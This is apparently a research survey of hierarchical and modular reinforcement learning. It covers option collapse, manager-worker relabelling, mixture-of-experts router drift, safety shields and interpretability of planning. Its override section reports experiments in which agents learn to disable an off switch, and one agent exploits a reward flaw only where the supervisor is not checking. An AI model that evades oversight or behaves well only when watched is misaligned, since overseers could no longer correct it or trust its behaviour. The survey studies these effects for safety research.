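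The Termination Critic comes closest of these methods to letting an observer predict where an option will end, but its objective doesn't guarantee that the end is useful. Always ending in the same state minimises the entropy, whichever state that is, and in a small test the algorithm tended to settle on the state that the option visited most often. A warehouse robot trained this way might always end an option at a busy junction, which would be easy to predict but might have little to do with delivering crates. The method also assumes that every option eventually stops. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw no sign that their options failed to stop, but they had no general way to prevent it.

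Liu and Jing's proof covers stopping rules trained on return, so it doesn't apply directly to the Termination Critic or to an agent trained with a deliberation cost. It doesn't settle whether either method can be guaranteed to help. A better stopping rule also doesn't repair a locked sub-policy. If the sub-policy has locked onto moving into a wall, an agent that commits to the option will keep pushing against the wall until the option stops, while an agent that chooses again at every step may escape. A longer-lasting option could therefore be worse than a collapsed one for an agent that commits to its options.

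### Reading the labels of a collapsed gate

Suppose engineers install the designer's FETCH, CARRY and RECHARGE in the warehouse robot, then keep training every part with option-critic on the reward for deliveries. The labels in the log stay the same, but the training isn't designed to preserve what they originally meant.

If the options collapse to single steps, the log might show RECHARGE for one step in the middle of an aisle, because that sub-policy turns left there and a left turn is useful. An observer who expected the robot to drive to the dock would be wrong. The label correctly identifies the sub-policy that acted, but it gives almost no information about the next step or where the robot is going. If one option takes over instead, the log might show FETCH all day, even while the robot is charging. That label is stable and easy to read, but it doesn't show what the robot is doing.

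A run of identical labels can also be misleading. In Ammoura and colleagues' grid, ordinary option-critic stopped its options about 17 times per episode but switched to a different option only about 7 times, because the gate otherwise chose the same option again. An observer who sees CARRY five times in a row can't tell whether the robot is committed to it or has chosen it again at each step. If the robot is choosing again each time, it could drop CARRY at any step.

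The robot may still pursue deliveries consistently, since every part learns from the reward for the whole task, but an observer can no longer read the option labels as subgoals. To find out whether this has happened, an engineer should record every stopping event as well as the label, and check how long the options last and what share of the time each one runs. She can also repeat Liu and Jing's test by making the gate choose again at every step. If the robot's behaviour doesn't change, the learned stopping rule was not keeping it committed to any option.

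## What goes wrong when several levels or modules learn together?

In a manager-worker system, the worker's pseudo-reward should keep the two levels' roles distinct, which option-critic's single reward doesn't ensure. But when both levels learn at the same time, each has to adapt as the other changes.

### The moving target

Suppose a manager orders a robot to move 8 metres east, and the worker has two steps to do it. Early in training, the worker covers only a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, so the robot moves 2 metres, then 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The system stores this result so that the manager can learn from it later. After more training, the worker covers half of the remaining distance at each step, so the same order now moves the robot 4 + 2 = 6 metres. The stored result is now out of date, and a manager that learns from it will underestimate how far the order moves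 the robot.

The manager's decision problem has changed even though the warehouse hasn't, because the result of each order depends on the worker's behaviour. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) identify two causes in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*: training changes the worker's policy, and the worker takes random actions to explore. Both change what an order leads the worker to do, and the manager can't learn the value of an order whose results keep changing.

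The two classic fixes keep the manager's old records but change the subgoals in them. The manager could instead learn only from fresh experience, but this needs far more data, which is hard to collect on a real robot.

### Two ways to relabel an order

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, in which a manager sets a target position every few steps and a worker earns more reward the closer it gets. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded target with one that would make the current worker take roughly the recorded actions. It tries ten candidates: the original target, the displacement the robot achieved, and eight random displacements close to that one. It keeps the candidate that gives the smallest squared difference between the recorded actions and the current worker's actions in the same states.

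In the example, the recorded moves were 2 and 1.5 metres. Three of the candidates might be:

| Candidate order | Present worker's moves in the recorded states | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m (original) | 4 and 3 | 6.25 |
| 3.5 m (distance achieved) | 1.75 and 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 4.5 m (random candidate) | 2.25 and 1.25 | 0.125 |

HIRO would relabel the order as 4.5 metres. The new record pairs that order with a result of 3.5 metres, which is nearly right because the current worker would cover about 3.4 metres.

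Levy and colleagues' *Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (HAC) would relabel the order as 3.5 metres, the distance the robot actually covered. A perfect worker ordered to go 3.5 metres would have gone exactly that far. The manager therefore learns as if its worker were already perfect, however much the real worker changes.

Relabelled subgoals always succeed, so the manager never learns that some subgoals are out of reach. HAC therefore tests a fraction of the subgoals by having the worker follow its current policy without random exploration. If the worker misses a tested subgoal, the manager receives a penalty equal to the maximum number of steps allowed.

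HAC also requires a reward that doesn't depend on the worker's route. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two workers that reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10. Because their returns differ, one can't replace the other. HIRO avoids this problem by keeping the rewards that the robot collected.

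### How well the repairs work

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated ant, which succeeded 99 per cent of the time in a maze, 92 per cent when it had to push a block out of the way, and 66 per cent when it had to push a block into a chasm to get across. These figures are averages over the best policy from each of ten runs. Without relabelling, the system did quite well on easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks.

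They also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the moving target. This helped on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills as the ant reached new areas. A frozen worker is easier to test and predict, but it has only the skills it learned before anyone knew what the task would require.

Levy and colleagues found that HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. But HAC also rewrites the goals in its records so that every level trains on some successes, and HIRO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relabelling rule. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared several rules on a U-shaped ant maze and found that HIRO's worked better than HAC's. Which rule works better probably depends on the task and its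 reward.

Liu and Jing address a gap in HIRO's relabelling. In the example, the manager learns about the order of 4.5 metres but nothing directly about the order of 8 metres, which it actually gave and may give again. Part of the record stays valid even when the worker changes, because the robot's move took it 2 metres from its starting point whatever the order was. Their method learns from such single moves. It estimates the value of an order together with a move and the number of steps left before the next order, then looks up the value for the move that the present worker would make. They combine this with HIRO-style learning from longer stretches, which gets 95 per cent of the weight.

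The new method succeeded in 32.8 per cent of attempts at the chasm task, against 9.6 per cent for the paper's own version of HIRO, over five pairs of runs. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 8.8 to 39.2 points. Removing the single-move learning lowered the success rate by about 19 points, so it matters despite its small weight. On the block-pushing task the rates were 14 and 0 per cent, and the interval for that difference includes zero. This version of HIRO did much worse than the original, which reached 66 per cent on the chasm task and 92 per cent on block pushing. The two papers measure success differently, which may explain some of the gap, but with such a weak baseline it is hard to tell how much the method would improve a well-tuned HIRO.

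Other recent work makes the levels depend less on each other during training instead of correcting the records. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) limits how much each option's training depends on the gate and the other options. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) notes that many modern methods train a general goal-reaching worker separately from the manager that proposes its goals.

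An engineer has the same problem as the manager, because the effect of an order changes over time. If she measured last month that an order of 8 metres moves the robot 3.5 metres, her forecast is now wrong by 2.5 metres, even though the order in the log is still 8 metres.

### Subgoals that people can't read

She can at least understand an order to move 8 metres east. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), the manager instead outputs a list of numbers that represents a direction in a *latent space*, an internal description of the game that the manager learns. The worker earns a pseudo-reward for changing the latent state in that direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

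Vezhnevets and colleagues train the manager separately from the worker, to output directions that tend to precede better-than-expected returns. They point out that if both levels were trained as one network, by passing corrections from the worker's actions back to the manager, the goals would lose any meaning as goals and become ordinary internal variables. The separately trained version also scored much better than the one trained as a single network.

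The goals now have a meaning within the system, but a person reading the log still sees only numbers. To interpret them, the researchers took each goal from a run of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and found the later frame that best matched it. Many goals matched the same few frames, two of which roughly corresponded to the ladder and the key that earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. In Seaquest, they gave the worker one fixed goal for a whole episode and watched what it did. With one such goal, the player's submarine surfaced for air.

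So the goals were not arbitrary, but FeUdal Networks still does badly on the first test of predictability, which is whether the subgoal is readable. The first method of interpretation needs future frames. The second works in advance, but only for goals that someone has already tried, and the manager can output any direction. If training continues, the latent space can also change, so the same numbers may mean something else later. Even a perfect translation wouldn't fully explain the worker's actions, because the worker sums the manager's recent goals and also learns from the game's reward.

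Readable goals don't necessarily make an agent less capable. When Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's target positions with goals in a learned space, success fell to zero on all three navigation tasks. They suggest that target positions help because the worker can earn useful rewards from the start, before the manager has learned anything. However, the learned-space version was their own adaptation of FeUdal Networks. Simulated robots also come with a ready-made list of positions, which an agent that sees only pixels doesn't have.

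### Router collapse

The same difficulties arise inside a single network with several modules. A router scores the modules for each input and either selects a few or blends their outputs. In *router collapse*, the router relies on a few modules for nearly all inputs. A module that happens to do slightly better at first receives more inputs, learns more from them, and scores higher still, while the neglected modules hardly learn. This resembles the form of option collapse in which one option runs throughout.

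*Load balancing* counters this with a penalty for spreading inputs unevenly across modules. A common version multiplies each module's share of the inputs by the average probability that the router assigns to that module, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the number of modules. With four modules, the penalty is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly and 4 if one module gets them all.

Spreading inputs evenly doesn't ensure that the modules do different jobs. A router that chose modules at random would spread the inputs evenly, but each module would then learn a bit of every job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore measured collapse and specialisation separately.

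They built artificial tasks from known rules. For example, given the numbers 1 and 2 and a label, the right answer might be 3 if the label means "add" and 2 if it means "multiply". Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so an ideal router could give every rule its own module. One measure of collapse is

C = 1 − R × p_min

where R is the number of modules and p_min is the share of inputs that goes to the least-used one. If the least-used of four modules gets 10 per cent, C is 0.6. A value of 0 means even use, and 1 means that some module is never used. For specialisation, one of their measures compares the router's choices for each rule with the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules.

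They trained about 20,000 models of four kinds, with between 2 and 32 rules:

| Model | What decides which module acts |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | nothing, since there is only one module |
| Modular | learned from the numbers and the rule's label |
| Modular, label only | learned from the rule's label alone |
| Ideal routing | fixed in advance, one module per rule |

Ideal routing performed best in most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Learned routing usually beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin. It also showed collapse and poor specialisation, and both got worse with more rules. Hiding the numbers from the router helped only slightly.

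This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to interpret a network's modules as sub-behaviours. Training failed to give each rule its own module, even though the tasks consisted of separate rules and, in one version, the router received only the rule's label. The gap might be smaller in practice, because Mittal and colleagues didn't tune their training settings. They suggest load balancing as one possible remedy.

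### Routing in language models under reinforcement learning

A *mixture-of-experts* language model uses routers on a large scale. Many of its layers contain a set of modules called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computation because most of the model is idle for any one token.

Reinforcement learning for such a model usually involves an inference engine, which generates answers, and a training engine, which recalculates the probability of each token to update the model. Even with identical weights, the two engines round numbers slightly differently. This hardly matters in most networks, but if two experts are almost tied for the last slot, the difference can change which one runs. Updates to the model cause the same problem, because the answers in a batch come from an older version of the router. Researchers call the resulting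 mismatch *router drift*.

Drift harms training in two ways. The training algorithm uses the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to decide how far to adjust the model, and a change of expert can alter this ratio even when the model has learned nothing. The algorithm may also adjust experts that had no part in producing the answer. As with a HIRO manager, the system learns from a record that no longer matches the parts below the router.

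Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the mismatch between the training and inference engines on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. With the same weights in both engines, about 10 per cent of routing decisions differed. Because every token passes through many routers, 94 per cent of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the engines' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts.

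To reduce the divergence between the training and inference engines, *Rollout Routing Replay* (R3) records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use them too. The router still learns how to weight the chosen experts. Replay halved the divergence to about 0.00075.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) had instead reduced the effect of routing disagreements without removing them. Its method, GSPO, modifies GRPO, a widely used algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average for the same question. GRPO calculates a probability ratio for every token, while GSPO uses the geometric mean of those ratios for the whole answer. If changes of expert double the probability of 10 tokens in a 100-token answer and leave the rest unchanged, GSPO's ratio rises only to 2^0.1, or about 1.07. According to the paper, GSPO removes the need for an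 earlier form of routing replay, which used extra memory and could limit the model's capacity.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods over 180 training steps. TIS, another method in their comparison, corrects each token's weight for the difference between the engines, up to a cap. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Updates per batch | Best score | Training collapsed at step |
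|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8 | 120 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.8 | – |
| GRPO with R3 | 8 | 68.1 | – |
| GSPO with R3 | 8 | 69.0 | – |
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with TIS | 1 | 66.2 | 105 |
| GRPO with R3 | 1 | 71.8 | – |
| GRPO with TIS and R3 | 1 | 70.1 | – |

Each score is the best point in a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little. The collapses are stronger evidence. No run with R3 collapsed, including in training on software tasks, where plain GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps.

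Later results for R3 are more mixed. *Relax* (2026) found that R3 reduced the mismatch by about 38 per cent on two training systems, but rewards followed the same course with or without it. In a matched pair of longer runs, *ReSPO* (2026) found that R3 raised the score late in training by 1.84 points and cut its fluctuation from 2.11 to 0.75 points. Replay therefore seems more useful for keeping long training runs stable than for speeding up learning.

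Replay may also train the wrong experts. Ma and colleagues argue that only the experts that produced an answer should learn from it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, reply that this biases the update by excluding experts the current router would choose. *PR2* (2026) raises a similar concern about experts that would become active after later updates. The disagreement is over whether training should match the model that gave the answer or the model now learning.

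Jin and colleagues keep the current routing and discard the 8 per cent of answers with the most drift. When answers came from older versions of the model, adding this filter to TIS raised the average peak score on two mathematics competitions by 5.5 points over TIS alone, and the combination beat R3 by 4.5 points. The benefit was less consistent when the answers were fresh. With one update per batch, the filter raised the score on logic puzzles from 66.1 to 73.9 but lowered it on one of the mathematics competitions from 80.0 to 78.5. Their measure of drift misses some changes because it compares only how often each expert runs over a whole answer. If one token switches from expert 4 to expert 5 and another switches from 5 to 4, the measure stays at zero.

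### Experts are seldom sub-behaviours

Despite the name, an expert in these models is seldom a sub-behaviour with a readable goal, such as FETCH or RECHARGE. The router selects it for a single token in a single layer, and several experts contribute to each result. An expert has no subgoal, pseudo-reward or stopping rule. Some experts may come to favour certain kinds of text, but that alone wouldn't show what the model's goals are.

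Jin and colleagues also point out that two different sets of experts can produce exactly the same output, so the routing log can change when the model's behaviour hasn't. Ma and colleagues found that running the same text and weights on another engine changed at least one expert for nearly every token, so a log of active experts isn't a repeatable record of how the model processed a sentence.

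## How does a learned policy respond to a gate that overrides it?

A designer can also keep the gate fixed and let only the policy beneath it learn. Many such gates *override* the policy, replacing the action it has chosen. For example, a person might stop a robot, or a filter might block a move it rates as unsafe. The gate determines what the robot does at that moment, but the policy keeps learning from the consequences. Depending on the learning algorithm, the policy may adapt to the overrides or behave as if they didn't exist.

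### The chosen action and the executed action

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always executes the action its policy chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its *modified-action MDP* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call the policy's own choices the *virtual policy* and the executed actions the *empirical policy*, which are the same when there are no overrides. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the policy would behave in other states before letting it act.

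Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the packing bench by a supervised aisle in 10 steps or by a detour in 14. Partway along the aisle, its policy chooses GO ON. On half of these trips, a supervisor overrides this choice with PULL OVER, which adds 20 steps. The aisle therefore takes 20 steps on average, so the detour is better. Whether the robot learns to take the detour depends on what its algorithm counts.

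### Which algorithms adapt

*Direct reward maximisation* scores each policy by the return it actually earns. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and shifting it towards those that score well. The aisle takes 20 steps and the detour takes 14, so the robot chooses the detour. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is optimal with the overrides in place.

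*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all next actions a′. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to execute the best next action. When the supervisor makes the robot pull over, the extra 20 steps count against PULL OVER, and the estimate for GO ON stays the same. Q-learning therefore values the aisle at 10 steps and the robot takes it on every trip, averaging 20. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the same problem without any overrides.

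*Sarsa* uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum, and it has two versions when actions can be overridden. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose, so it also values the aisle at 10. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the robot executes, so it values the aisle at 20 and takes the detour. But it accounts only for later overrides and treats its current choice as certain to be executed, so it would still choose GO ON if the robot were in the aisle.

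Now suppose the robot has an action that takes 2 steps and prevents the override. The aisle then takes 12 steps in all.

| Algorithm | Value it gives the aisle | Choice | Choice if it can prevent the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | 20 steps | detour, 14 | prevent it, 12 |
| Q-learning | 10 steps | aisle, 20 on average | aisle, 20 on average |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 steps | aisle, 20 on average | aisle, 20 on average |
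| Empirical Sarsa | 20 steps | detour, 14 | prevent it, 12 |

The robot's preference for preventing the override comes entirely from the penalty on steps, since it received no reward for escaping supervision. Q-learning doesn't produce this preference because it already estimates the aisle trip at 10 steps, and the extra action would only make the trip longer.

This result depends on which action the engineers record for training. If they record the action that the policy proposed instead of the one executed, the 20 steps count against GO ON and Q-learning adapts to the overrides too. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can choose between the two treatments only if the override depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. In the benchmark of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), recording the executed action improved the performance of methods that move an unsafe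 action to a nearby safe one, but reduced it for methods that substitute a different safe action.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had studied a narrower version of this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the policy π with a fixed policy π_INT, so that the agent follows

θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π

where I, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that such a call takes effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that θ must stay low enough for the agent to keep learning, but should approach 1 in the long run because people want the agent to respond.

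An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it learns while people interrupt it would, in the limit, be optimal without further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough, as does a modified version of Sarsa, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the policy.

The proof's exploration condition requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, which a supervisor can easily prevent. If the supervisor overrode GO ON on every trip, the robot would never execute it, and the robot's estimate for that action would stay at its arbitrary starting value. Occasional random choices by the policy would not help, because the supervisor would override GO ON then too.

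*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a similar requirement to the goal instead of the algorithm. A goal is interruptible only if the possibility of an interruption never changes which actions are optimal. The goal of delivering crates in the fewest steps fails this test because the supervisor's overrides make the detour the best route instead of the aisle.

### The experiments of 2021

Langlois and Everitt ran all four kinds of algorithm in three small environments. In one, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real. The reward function had a flaw, and exploiting it gave a higher reward than completing the task (1 instead of 0 in simulation, and 3 instead of 2 for real). Before the agent acted for real, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor ended the run with a reward of −3.

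Each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in the reward, but the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody overrode it, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa were arguably preferable, even though they earned the least, because they made the flaw obvious to the overseer.

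The other two environments were grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues (2017). In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the route gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. Over 15 runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa typically left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores overrides therefore also ignores damage to its control over its own actions.

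The difference depends more on an algorithm's objective than on whether it is *on-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following. Leike and colleagues had suspected the latter, but virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. The convergence proofs cover only agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, so they do not apply to large neural networks.

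### What a shield guarantees

A *shield* is an override computed from a safety specification. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard construction. It requires a model of everything in the environment that affects safety and treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. The shield permits every action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification forever, whatever the environment does. A *pre-shield* removes all other actions before the policy chooses, while a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

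If chance plays a part, a shield may only be able to limit risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose the warehouse robot is waiting at a crossing used by forklifts. GO ON has a 0.1 chance of leading to a cell where a collision is certain, and a 0.9 chance of leading to one where the later risk is 0.01. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks it. If every action is over the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky.

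In a deterministic environment with an accurate model, the agent never violates the specification while the shield is in place. The guarantee is weaker in a stochastic environment, because m(s′) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but the shield permits the robot to take a risk of 0.05 at each crossing. After twenty such crossings with independent risks, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

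The shield's guarantee, like the compositional guarantee for chained options, holds only under its stated conditions, including that the shield stays on. It applies to the policy and the shield together, so it doesn't cover how the policy would behave alone.

### Taking the shield away

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield calculated the risk of a collision at each crossing during play. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network, and their reward encouraged them to risk cutting off the opponent.

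The researchers trained one agent without a shield and one with a shield that blocked any action whose collision risk was above 0.01. Two more agents trained with *informed shields*, which also gave a penalty of 100 for each action they blocked. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
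|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

Every agent with a shield did better during training than the one without. But once the shield was off, the agent that had trained without it won the most games. With the shield on, all four agents won about equally often.

Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent behind an ordinary shield never experiences what happens after an unsafe action, so that action can look like a good one. This is the exploration problem again, because the agent can't learn the real value of an action that the shield always blocks. The penalties narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early, since it punishes actions that could lead to a collision later instead of the ones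 that directly cause it. Playing 1,000 games reduces the effect of luck in play, but it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Pranger and Könighofer report more recent comparisons, averaged over five training runs. In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In a second grid, a patrolling adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, while the shielded one soon learned to reach the goal. These results support using a shield during training. They don't conflict with the Snake experiment, because Pranger and Könighofer did not test the shield-trained policies with the shields removed.

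### Keeping the same filter

An engineer can avoid the problem by never removing the safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recommends training a policy inside a filter and deploying it with the same one. It notes that a policy trained without a filter may keep attempting unsafe actions after one is added. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls using the same filter in both phases critical, because its robot policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

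In these systems the policy adapts to the filter by design, much as the reward maximiser adapts to the supervisor by taking the detour, and overrides become rarer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows this for a simulated drifting car, whose filter corrected the steering heavily at first and much less later in training. But a low rate of overrides doesn't show that the policy would be safe without the filter. The Snake agents trained with informed shields also had an incentive to propose fewer blocked actions, yet without the shields they did worse than the agent that had never had one.

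According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), an unsafe policy can trigger so many corrections that the system drifts far from its intended behaviour, even though every executed action is safe. The paper's training method aims to make the policy itself safer by alternating between steps that improve task performance and steps that correct unsafe outputs.

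### A shield over a power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combines a shield with a hierarchy. An upper policy proposes changes to a simulated electricity grid, such as disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the next step and vetoes a change that would overload a line. In the hardest test, Malik cut a line at the start of each run and counted how many of 200 steps the grid survived. These are averages over 20 runs, and a loading above 1 means that a line has exceeded its limit:

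| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The hierarchy survived every run and hardly needed the shield. In the middle row, the average peak was over the limit even with the shield in place. This is likely because the shield looks only one step ahead and can only choose among the available actions, which may not be enough to relieve an overload after an outage.

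The advantage didn't carry over to a larger grid, where the single policy without a shield also survived all 200 steps. Its peak loading was 0.88, against 0.87 for the hierarchy with a safety filter. The hierarchy without a filter came closest to the limit, at 0.98. The paper is an unfinished preprint, with placeholder figures and inconsistent descriptions of its set-up, so its numbers are weak evidence.

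### After the supervisor hands back control

An override can also affect what the policy does afterwards. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that had to fly past ten other aircraft. The drone could track at most three of them at once and received its destination only occasionally, so its policy relied on a memory of earlier observations. During an override, this memory kept updating from manoeuvres the policy had not chosen.

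The researchers ran each flight twice from the same start with the same random seed, once without interruption and once with a supervisor briefly taking control. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of control returning to the policy, to avoid blaming the policy for the supervisor's mistakes. In 15 per cent of the remaining pairs, the standard policy collided after regaining control but not in the uninterrupted flight. In 23 per cent, it failed the interrupted flight but completed the uninterrupted one.

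The supervisor had also moved the drone, so the memory might not have caused the harm. To test this, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position and current observations unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory did some harm on its own. Clearing the memory when the policy regained control made matters worse, because it also erased useful information. Long overrides did the most damage. In one test, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in about 48 per cent of pairs with one 20-step override, and in about 35 per cent of pairs with three separate 10-step overrides.

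All the policies were trained with overrides, so that training alone didn't solve the problem. Giving the network two more inputs helped: the action it had last proposed, and whether a supervisor had replaced it. Three designs with these inputs cut the collision figure from 15 per cent to between 4 and 6, and the share of lost flights from 23 per cent to between 7 and 14. In a test where a human operator interrupted 40 flights for each design, the added inputs cut the share of lost flights from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25. The study used a flat, simplified airspace, one human operator and few training runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

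### Recording what the policy proposed

An engineer who knows a fixed gate's rule can predict which actions it will block and, if it always substitutes the same action, what the robot will do instead. But she can't infer the policy's goal this way. With the shield on, the four Snake policies won between 906 and 925 games, and an observer couldn't have known from those games that one of them would win only 698 without it.

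Recording both what the policy proposed and what the robot executed gives her more information, but what she can infer from it depends on the learning algorithm. A robot trained by Q-learning keeps proposing GO ON in the supervised aisle, so the record shows a conflict between the policy and the supervisor at every override. A reward maximiser takes the detour, so the record shows no conflict, just as it would if the robot had learned to keep out of people's way.

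In this example, she could tell the two explanations apart by retraining the robot with fewer overrides. The aisle takes 10 + 20p steps on average, where p is the share of trips on which the supervisor steps in, so it takes fewer steps than the detour when p is below one in five. If the robot had been taking the detour only to save steps, it would go back to the aisle once p fell below that level.

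## Do end-to-end policies form subgoals and gates of their own?

When a robot keeps taking the detour, an engineer can vary how often the supervisor steps in and watch what the robot does, or she could look for the reason inside its network. The best argument for end-to-end training relies on the second method. Designed gates often lose their meaning once training changes them, so perhaps designers should impose no structure, let training build what the task needs, and examine the trained network afterwards. This makes an agent more predictable only if people can find the structure that training built and if that structure controls what the agent does.

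### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game without an explicit model of how moves change the board. The network, a type called DRC, has three layers of memory, each laid out as a grid that matches the board. It updates all three layers three times before each move.

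Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". They tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that only weight and add up a network's activations. Probes that received the 32 numbers one layer held for a square predicted both facts far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network's memory must already have contained information about its future moves.

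The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network starts on a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions better. An observer who decodes the plan too early may therefore see one that the network is about to change.

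A probe can also find information that a network never uses. To check, the researchers edited the plan. They took the weights that a probe had learned for "never" and added them to the network's memory at squares on a short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of a longer route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. They used 200 levels with two ways for the agent to walk and 200 with two ways to push a box, and compared the results with random edits of similar size:

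| Layer edited | Longer walk, probe's edit | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push, probe's edit | Longer push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

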